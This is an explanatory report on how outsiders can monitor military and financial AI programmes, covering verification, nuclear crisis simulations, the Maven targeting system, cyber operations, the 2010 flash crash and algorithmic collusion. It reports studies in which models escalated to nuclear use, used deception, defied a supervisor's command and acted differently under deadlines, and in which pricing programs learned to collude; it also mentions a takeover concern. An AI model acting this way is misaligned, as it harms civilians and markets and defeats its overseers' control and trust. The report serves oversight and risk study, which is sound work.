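# Monitoring military and financial AI programmes as capabilities approach human level

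## Why defence and finance are singled out

Monitoring of military and financial AI is the regular collection of information, by someone outside the organisations concerned, about the artificial intelligence that armed forces, banks and investment funds build or use. It aims to detect changes in risk while there is still time to act. The outsider may be a parliament, another state, or a supervisor, which is a public authority that oversees financial firms, such as a central bank or securities regulator. An AI programme is an organised effort by a state, contractor or firm to build or use AI systems, whether that is a laboratory training its own model or a trading desk renting one.

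Writers on the risks of advanced AI singled out defence and finance in the early 2010s. In both sectors, fast decisions often beat slow ones, and operators have good reasons for secrecy. The concern grows as AI approaches human level, the point at which it does most intellectual work as well as skilled people.

### Disclosure, access and verification

A monitor has three tools: disclosure, access and verification. Suppose a defence ministry uses a decision-support system to propose targets from drone footage, leaving the decision to a person. Disclosure is information that the operator hands over about itself, such as the ministry telling a parliamentary committee that an officer studies every proposal for at least a minute. The committee has access if its engineers may run the software on test footage, read its logs and question the officers. Verification is a check that does not rely on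 the ministry's word, such as a sealed recorder that times the gap between each proposal and its approval and that the ministry cannot edit.

Suppose a fund trades through an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. The fund discloses to its supervisor that the agent cannot place orders above a certain size without a trader's consent. With access, the supervisor could examine the agent's code and limits. To verify the claim, the supervisor could compare it with the exchange's record of orders. Verification is easier in finance because exchanges routinely keep such records, while armies rarely have an equivalent that an outsider could consult.

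An outside evaluator can be given access to information that is not disclosed to everyone else. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a recent case outside defence and finance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers of the published report have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. The exercise was also at most a partial verification, because the data came from Anthropic.

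### The argument from rivalry

The case for monitoring military and financial AI in particular owes much to *Autonomous systems are imminent*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013). He observed that most systems at the time behaved in pre-programmed ways, and that a person decided what to do whenever a situation required something new. New actions could therefore happen no faster than a person could think. Where rivals compete on speed, whoever removes this limit gains an advantage, and the others come under pressure to follow.

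His main economic example was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds, so a trader who stops to approve each order loses. He thought the pressure was even stronger in war, where the speed of a missile-defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome can decide whether people live. He cited a 2010 report in which the US Air Force predicted that humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030, and a 2011 report in which the Defense Department set full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground-based weapons. Slides on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2014), list both military command and financial decision-making as areas of time-critical competition.

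Cost is another reason to make these systems autonomous. Once one is built, it can be copied cheaply, without adding people to run each copy.

Under these pressures, designers will want systems that act roughly rationally. In his journal article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, Omohundro argues that rational systems share drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency, which adds a reason to worry about what the machines will do with their authority. His claim about drives is more speculative than the rest of the argument, but the case for monitoring doesn't depend on it, since a fast system with an ordinary bug is dangerous enough to justify monitoring.

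Speed alone, however, would favour simple programs over intelligent ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) links speed to intelligence by arguing that market prices absorb knowledge from many sources, so a trading program profits from using more information as well as from being faster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means human-level AI.) Even investors with long horizons benefit from reaching a conclusion before their competitors do. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected financial markets to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, leaving people little opportunity to vet every decision.

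Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a planned military shift from people "in the loop" to people "on the loop". With a person in the loop, a weapon cannot begin a possibly lethal action until that person gives the order. With a person on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while the person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. This comes close to an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some missile defences already left their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy generalise from such cases to any broad domain with high stakes, adversaries and a need to act rapidly. If one side hands more control to its machines, the other may have little choice but to do the same.

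A person who is formally in charge may have little real control. Doctors who trust a medical advice program may start to follow its recommendations automatically. Officials who follow procedure to the letter escape blame for the result, and following a machine's advice would protect them even better. A soldier who trusts a robot to point out snipers and shoots at them is arguably already carrying out the robot's orders, so arming the robot would only remove a formality.

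The first two steps of the argument, that rivalry creates pressure for speed and that speed pushes people out of decisions, fit trading and missile defence well. The last step, that the *most capable* systems will gain authority in these fields first, has less support. The early examples were narrow systems, and Sotala and Yampolskiy call the missile defences automatic rather than autonomous. A general model that takes several seconds to compose an answer is useless when decisions must be made in milliseconds. It suits slower work such as campaign planning or investment research, where people nominally have time to check its output and the danger is more that they will defer to it or be overworked than that events will move too fast for them.

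### Two objections

Firms and armies suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which ought to make them careful. Automation spreads easily where a task is already specialised or where someone else suffers from the errors. It should spread less easily to strategy, because the flaws in a plan may only become clear after money or lives have been lost. Directors answer to shareholders, insurers might refuse to pay if managers deliberately removed themselves from a decision, and a commander who trusts a faulty system may die as a result. On this view, AI will enter both sectors as an adviser, and people will keep making the decisions.

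Trading does not fit this objection well. Trading firms entrust enormous sums to software, even though a single fault once cost one of them $440 million in less than an hour. Defenders of the objection can answer that trading programs have separate risk controls, and that the sophisticated part often only predicts prices, while simple rules turn those predictions into orders. These are fair points, but the controls are usually software too, and outsiders cannot see how good they are.

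Self-interest makes a sudden handover less likely, but it is less likely to stop a gradual one, since a firm can widen a system's powers after each good year, as it would a junior employee's. It also gives operators a reason to prevent only their own losses, while a fund's failure can hurt its lenders and a targeting system's failure may hurt civilians. Desperation weakens caution further. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay the economist James Miller's point that someone losing a war might rationally release even a potentially dangerous system.

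The other objection is that armies and funds no longer lead AI development. Chatham House, the London policy institute, noted signs that AI expertise was moving from military to commercial enterprises as the market for autonomous vehicles and drones grew. It added that a ban on military use of an autonomous technology may be impractical if an equal or better version is on sale. The objection is stronger now that the most capable general-purpose models, as of 2026, come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

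This seems right, and it changes the case for monitoring. Ministries and hedge funds have unusually strong reasons to give a human-level system authority soon after it exists, and that is enough to justify monitoring them even if neither builds the first one. But a monitor who looks only inside ministries and funds will miss much of what matters, because a third-party provider holds the model. This is an outside company whose models, cloud or software they depend on.

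### Why "human level" has no agreed marker

The definitions of human-level intelligence do not give monitors a clear threshold to watch for. An article in a US military journal from NDU Press (2015) defined it as "intelligence equal to that of human beings", which offers no way to test a system. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided narrow AI sharply from AGI but admitted that they did so for simplicity. They also cite Ben Goertzel, who had earlier found no clear boundary between the two and judged that attempts to set criteria had failed.

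Recent forecasters have tried to be more exact. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These definitions are clearer, but the first depends on a choice that no company will face in that form, and the second on a list of tasks that nobody has written down.

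The deeper problem is that machine ability is uneven. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same month, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such systems therefore can't be ranked above or below "human" on a single scale. Thresholds of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, avoid this problem because they don't measure ability.

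### Capabilities at the end of 2026

METR's time horizon, the best-known gauge, is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that a model completes with 50% probability. In recent measurements, this length doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. But once a model solves nearly every task in the set used for any such gauge, the set cannot show how much further the model's ability extends. METR's update of 20 November added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note the problem in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

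A monitor who treats every tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon as an equal gain will misjudge the pace of progress. The usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

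Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on those same tasks, a point Newsroom America makes about coding and mathematics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real work was messier and that the tasks AI could finish were much shorter. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could finish at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The internal data are probably more relevant to defence and finance, where much of the work is also messy.

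METR's inquiry at Anthropic measured the speed of progress. Infobae reports that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, with much uncertainty, and warned that the underlying index relies heavily on easily checked tasks. *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, says that OpenAI has classified its Astra 6.2 model as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement, but a personal blog is weak support for such an important claim.

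### How far forecasts differ

The METR report led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. All the contributors to the update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of one by the end of 2028. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and they describe the work as hurried. The METR report, whose best evidence is not public, influenced them more than any other source.

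Others disagree in both directions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Naam thinks such forecasts rest on charts that badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between the charts and practice is widening.

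The disagreement affects how monitoring should be designed. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it collapses when nothing decisive happens that year. Treaties are especially likely to need too much time. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Goertzel's suggestion that governments might act only after a "Sputnik" moment had made the prospect of AGI obvious, and that human-level AI could then arrive well before they had finished negotiating.

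## Military uses that warrant oversight

The Pentagon has more than 685 AI projects tied to weapons systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An outside monitor could not follow them all closely, but four tests can help it decide which uses matter most: how much harm the worst plausible outcome would do (severity), how long a person has to notice a mistake and stop it (time), whether anyone can undo the action afterwards (reversibility), and how much the danger rises as general-purpose models improve (growth). Growth matters especially to a monitor that has to stay useful as AI approaches human level.

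*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) proposes a simpler filter. A system would get extra oversight if it depends on machine learning, with its characteristic faults, and helps to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person approves the result. This improves on definitions that require "full autonomy" or superhuman learning, which exclude most systems in service. But the filter only sorts systems into two groups, and it leaves out most cyber operations and the development of the models themselves.

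Judged by the four tests, six military uses rank roughly as follows, with the most worrying first.

| Use | Worst plausible outcome | Time to intervene | Reversible? | Growth with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning and command | Nuclear war | Minutes | No | Moderate |
| Classified development of frontier models | Loss of control over a very capable system, or one state's dominance | Months, perhaps less later | Partly | Very high |
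| Offensive cyber operations | Collapse of power, water or hospital systems | Seconds to weeks | Partly | Very high |
| Target selection and decision support | Mass civilian deaths | Seconds to days | No | Moderate |
| Autonomous weapons | Unlawful killings, or a border clash that becomes a war | Often none | No | Low to moderate |
| Intelligence analysis | A war or strike that rests on a false report | Hours to weeks | Yes, until someone acts on it | High |

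The order is a judgement, and people could reasonably dispute the middle of it. The tests also don't measure how widely armed forces already use a system, so a monitor with few staff might well start with targeting, where AI is already used on a large scale.

Targeting and autonomous weapons are dangerous with weak AI because it is unreliable, and a better model may reduce the harm. Cyber operations and automated AI research become dangerous when AI is capable enough to do them well. Nuclear command is dangerous with either weak or strong AI, because a poor system may raise a false alarm and people may stop questioning a good one.

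### Nuclear warning and command

AI could search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch, sort reports for commanders, or propose responses. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Better models might prevent such alarms, but an officer who has seen a system be right for years would find it harder to reject a false one.

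There is no public evidence that any state has given a modern AI model authority over nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These pledges cover the decision itself, but a model could still shape the assessments and options that reach the person who decides.

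A United States plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, could bring AI closer to that decision. It is meant to link sensors and commanders across the armed services, with AI organising and analysing the incoming data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The plan isn't proof that a language model is used anywhere in the nuclear chain today, but it does make the way such models behave in a crisis a practical question.

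### How models behave in simulated crises

Outsiders cannot watch a model advise a government in a real crisis, so researchers test models in simulated crises. Much of this work follows the design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three starting situations, with ten simulations for each combination.

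Every model escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario, where no nation had attacked another. Among the models with safety training, GPT-3.5 escalated the most, and its average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety or instruction training used them in about 7% of its actions.

Those models are obsolete, but later ones have produced similar results. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Agents took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and some launched a nuclear strike in defiance of their supervisor's command. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem, so a monitor cannot assume that the next generation of models will be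 free of it.

The most detailed record of newer models comes from a tournament at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. To imitate accidents and unauthorised acts, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

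At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a lesser action to the maximum level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

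GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a fixed last turn it used them every time and won 75%. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have called it the safest of the three models. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The sample of 21 games is also small.

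Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI, ran a simpler test many more times. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

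The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

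GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions, but it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games. Part of the gap arises because a game lasts about eleven turns, and each turn is another chance to use nuclear weapons. The rest probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models had an opponent to beat and a way to win.

### Whether a prompted game says anything about a fielded system

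The gap between those results supports a common objection, that outcomes in such experiments depend more on the game than on the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. In a separate test, a short instruction to consider de-escalation cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

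There are other reasons to doubt these results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) argues that much of this research lets models act freely in synthetic worlds, whereas real strategic exercises impose fixed roles, limited options and structured rounds. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as private signals and consultation with allies. They also have no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether generals would have chosen nuclear options more or less often than GLM did.

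Given this objection, none of these numbers can be read as a probability of war, but the experiments are still useful. If a short instruction can halve escalation, as Elbaum and Panter found, a careless or hawkish one could presumably raise it, and outsiders rarely see the instructions a ministry gives its models. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their goals, so an officer who found the advice too timid might remove the instruction.

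Other small changes can affect models' nuclear choices. In Jensen and colleagues' test, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points, but had little effect on most models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game and found that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

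Knowing which model a ministry has bought is of limited use to a monitor. The monitor would need to test the system as the ministry runs it, with the same instructions, documents and tools, and repeat each test many times, both with and without a deadline.

### Target selection and other decision support

A decision-support system for targeting gathers data from many sensors, marks possible targets and proposes how to attack them. The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage, and the company Palantir later turned it into a full command system. In Palantir's demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and recommends a weapon for each target. Users can also ask it questions in ordinary language. According to Newsmax's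 *AI at War* (2026), Anthropic's Claude supplied that function in April 2026, but the arrangement was ending after a dispute over limits on military use.

Maven has spread quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026. By September, a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). If the two figures count the same thing, use grew fivefold in half a year. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A fault in Maven would now affect more people, and there would be fewer separate systems to check its output against. NATO has its own version, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender as another deployed system.

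The time available for human judgement depends on the workload. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in one army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

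The reported pace in the 2026 war with Iran was slower. Maven helped to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware, and CSIS estimated that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026) reports that Palantir says people select and approve every target. But the public does not know how long each approval took or how often anyone refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether people reviewed the targets carefully or approved them out of habit.

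Unreliability is the main danger with present systems. Machine-learning models often fail in conditions that differ from their training data, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in the desert. Repeatedly adjusting a model for one theatre of war can worsen its performance in another, and the operators may not notice until it fails.

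A more capable model should make fewer such errors, but militaries are also likely to use it for more tasks. The Pentagon was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of strike options in Iran, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is transforming the US military*. It is much harder for a person to check whether a plan for a whole campaign has overlooked something than to check whether a picture shows a tank. Researchers have begun to build tests for this wider role. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses 90 simulated conflicts to measure the legal and moral risk in models' choices of targets.

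### Whether AI support reduces civilian harm

There is a serious case for using AI in targeting. Software can compare more sources than a tired analyst and show every no-strike zone on the same screen as the target. It does not act out of fear or revenge. It could also take over routine searching, giving staff more time to study doubtful cases. If these benefits are real, a rule that discouraged AI support would lead to more civilian deaths.

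The evidence for the benefits of military AI is thin. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The United States tried out early military AI in Somalia, and an independent analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm there. It also found that harm increased after the technology was introduced. Shabibi's companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), disputes advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate.

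An increase after Maven arrived does not prove that Maven caused it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began, and early Maven was far cruder than the present system. Still, those who claim the benefit should have to prove it, because the armed forces hold the records that could demonstrate it.

Both sides can be partly right, because a more accurate system can still lead to more total harm. If a system halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let an army attack four times as often, the number of such strikes would double. A useful comparison would therefore count both mistakes per strike and total strikes, with and without AI, under the same rules of engagement.

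After a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, a Ukrainian drone developer said that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). This is an informed opinion about a type of failure, but it does not show that AI chose the school. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need the system's recommendation, the data behind it and the record of who approved the attack.

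### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon leaves even less room for correction. Its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains in a report on the Geneva talks. Nobody can intervene after launch unless the weapon has a working recall link. At the talks, states agreed in November 2026 to keep discussing rules for two more years.

Several drones with some AI capability are in service. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Russia's Lancet, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Turkey's Kargu. The Lancet reportedly selects targets with AI and has been widely used in Ukraine. But public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The same drone may need human authorisation on one mission and act alone on the next, so an inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell whether a person had authorised an attack.

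These weapons rank below targeting software mainly because a single drone can do only so much damage. That limit would not hold for a large swarm or for a weapon on a tense border. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Progress in general-purpose models matters less for these weapons than for other uses, because a cheap drone has little computing power on board and needs to recognise only a few kinds of object. Better recognition might reduce mistakes, but it would also encourage armies to release more weapons without supervision.

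### Intelligence analysis

Analysts use AI to search imagery, translate and summarise reports, and look for patterns. This seems the least alarming use, because a false report does harm only if someone acts on it, and there is often time to check it first. By Whitworth's account, however, some of that checking was due to end. According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, he said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in that particular product. This is a second-hand report of a plan, and it does not establish what Maven now sends. GZERO Media says there is also evidence that US forces used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but what it did there is unclear.

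The risk grows with capability because general-purpose models do intelligence analysis directly. An analyst may spot a weak model's clumsy errors, but a strong model's errors are harder to notice because its assessments are fluent, reasoned and usually right. Those errors could then spread. If a target list and a warning assessment both draw on the same machine-written report, a mistake in it will appear in both and look like confirmation. A monitor should therefore ask which other systems use the output, and whether anyone can trace a claim back to the original image or intercept.

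### Offensive cyber operations

In an offensive cyber operation, AI can look for flaws in software, write code to exploit them and find a way through the target's network. A weak model helps with only parts of this work, and the attack usually fails if its code doesn't work, so greater reliability makes this use more dangerous, even though it would make targeting safer. A strong AI agent could carry out the whole operation against many networks at once, faster than defenders could respond.

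AI is likely to improve quickly at hacking, because reinforcement learning suits tasks where success is easy to check, and an agent either gains access to a system or doesn't. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a high score on a hacking test is not evidence of how a military unit intends to use the AI.

Public evidence on military use of AI is very poor. Armed forces hide their cyber tools because the flaws these tools exploit lose their value once the victim repairs them, so the lack of evidence is not reassuring. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which several Western governments attributed to the Russian military, gives some idea of the stakes. It began in Ukraine and spread without AI to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. An AI agent that adapted to each new network might be harder to contain, and its operators might be unable to stop it.

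Cyber operations can also escalate a conflict by mistake. A state that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to shut the grid down. If it thinks an AI agent could act within seconds, it has a reason to strike first.

### Classified development of frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A state could secretly train one, or take a company's model and secretly develop it further. There is no public evidence that any state has secretly trained a frontier model. The known military projects are more modest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, list Scale AI's Defense Llama and ChatBIT, a Chinese military model, as being at the demonstration stage. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships through which defence contractors obtain frontier models from AI companies.

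States might stop relying on companies if the most capable models seemed decisive in war. A classified programme would have fewer outside testers, and its managers might remove safety training that interfered with military tasks. The 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues hints at the danger, since the version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons far more often than any other model. The comparison is imperfect, because that version had also never learned to follow instructions properly.

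Automated AI research would increase the risks further. A secret programme with enough computing power that used AI in its own research as heavily as Anthropic does might advance just as fast. Its own government might then struggle to keep up, and its rivals even more so. Rivals who suspected such a programme might try to sabotage it. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposed form of deterrence that relies on the threat of such sabotage.

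At present, this use leaves outsiders more time to intervene than the others do. A large training run takes months, and a state can still stop it or test the model before anyone uses it. Once the state has copied the model to many sites, or a spy has stolen it, these steps may not be enough. If AI shortens research from months to weeks, a monitor that reports once a year will learn of the programme too late.

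## Financial uses that warrant oversight

The first harm from a financial mistake is usually lost money, which can often be repaid. Exchanges cancel mistaken trades, courts order refunds, and central banks lend to sound banks that run short of cash. Most military harm has no such remedy. But financial losses spread quickly, because firms owe each other money and own the same assets. When a fund has to sell in a hurry, it lowers the value of those assets for other firms that hold them.

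The table ranks five financial uses by the same tests as the military ones. Market infrastructure here means the exchanges, payment systems and clearing houses that other firms rely on. (A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, and pays if either defaults.)

| Use | Worst plausible outcome | Time to intervene | Reversible? | Growth with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market infrastructure | Payments or clearing stop across a country | Minutes to hours | Partly | High, mainly because attackers improve |
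| Automated trading | A crash that spreads across markets | Often under a second | Partly | Moderate now, high if general models take over decisions |
| Large models that trading firms train themselves | A very capable model that no outsider has tested | Months | Not once the public can download it | Very high |
| Risk and credit models shared by many firms | Many lenders make the same bad bet | Months, then days | Partly | High |
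| Agents that move money | Theft or mistaken payments on a large scale | Seconds | Sometimes | High |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Infrastructure comes first because a country has few substitutes for its main payment system. Agents come last because banks can cap or freeze individual payments, though this helps less if thousands of agents make the same mistake at once.

### Failures at machine speed

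On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said that an investment company had used a simple program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

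High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall. Individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for some minutes afterwards, and exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

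Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. US authorities also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it with large orders that he meant to cancel. Even with complete exchange records, the regulators needed almost five months to publish their account.

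Knight Capital, an American broker, failed on 1 August 2012 without any such chain reaction. Its technicians copied new order-routing code to only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned that function back on, and it kept sending orders because its check for when it had bought or sold enough no longer worked.

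Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight then made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight first put its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

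Neither program learned from data, and a careful reviewer could have found both faults in advance by reading the instruction to ignore price and by comparing Knight's servers, which would have revealed the missing code. A system that learns from data is harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set in training. It may also change after an inspector has approved it. Such a system adapts to other firms' systems, so testing one system alone may not predict how several will behave together.

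Exchanges and brokers have since added automatic limits and pauses. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested going further, with "kill switches" that could stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She has also said that having a person in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in *Agents of Change, Indeed*, from the newsletter rationals.

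A market-wide halt stops investors who need cash from selling, and people who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced such halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had closed the market twice and apparently sped up the selling.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Learning systems can also harm a market even when they work exactly as their owners hoped. Most experiments on this use Q-learning, in which a program tries actions and uses the resulting rewards to update its estimates of each action's long-term reward in each situation. Nobody programs it to cooperate with a rival, and it has no channel for making an agreement.

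The early work concerned shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had AI pricing programs compete with each other. The programs typically captured 70% to 90% of the possible gain from collusion, where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel. They kept prices high by responding with price cuts when a rival undercut them, then gradually returning to the high price.

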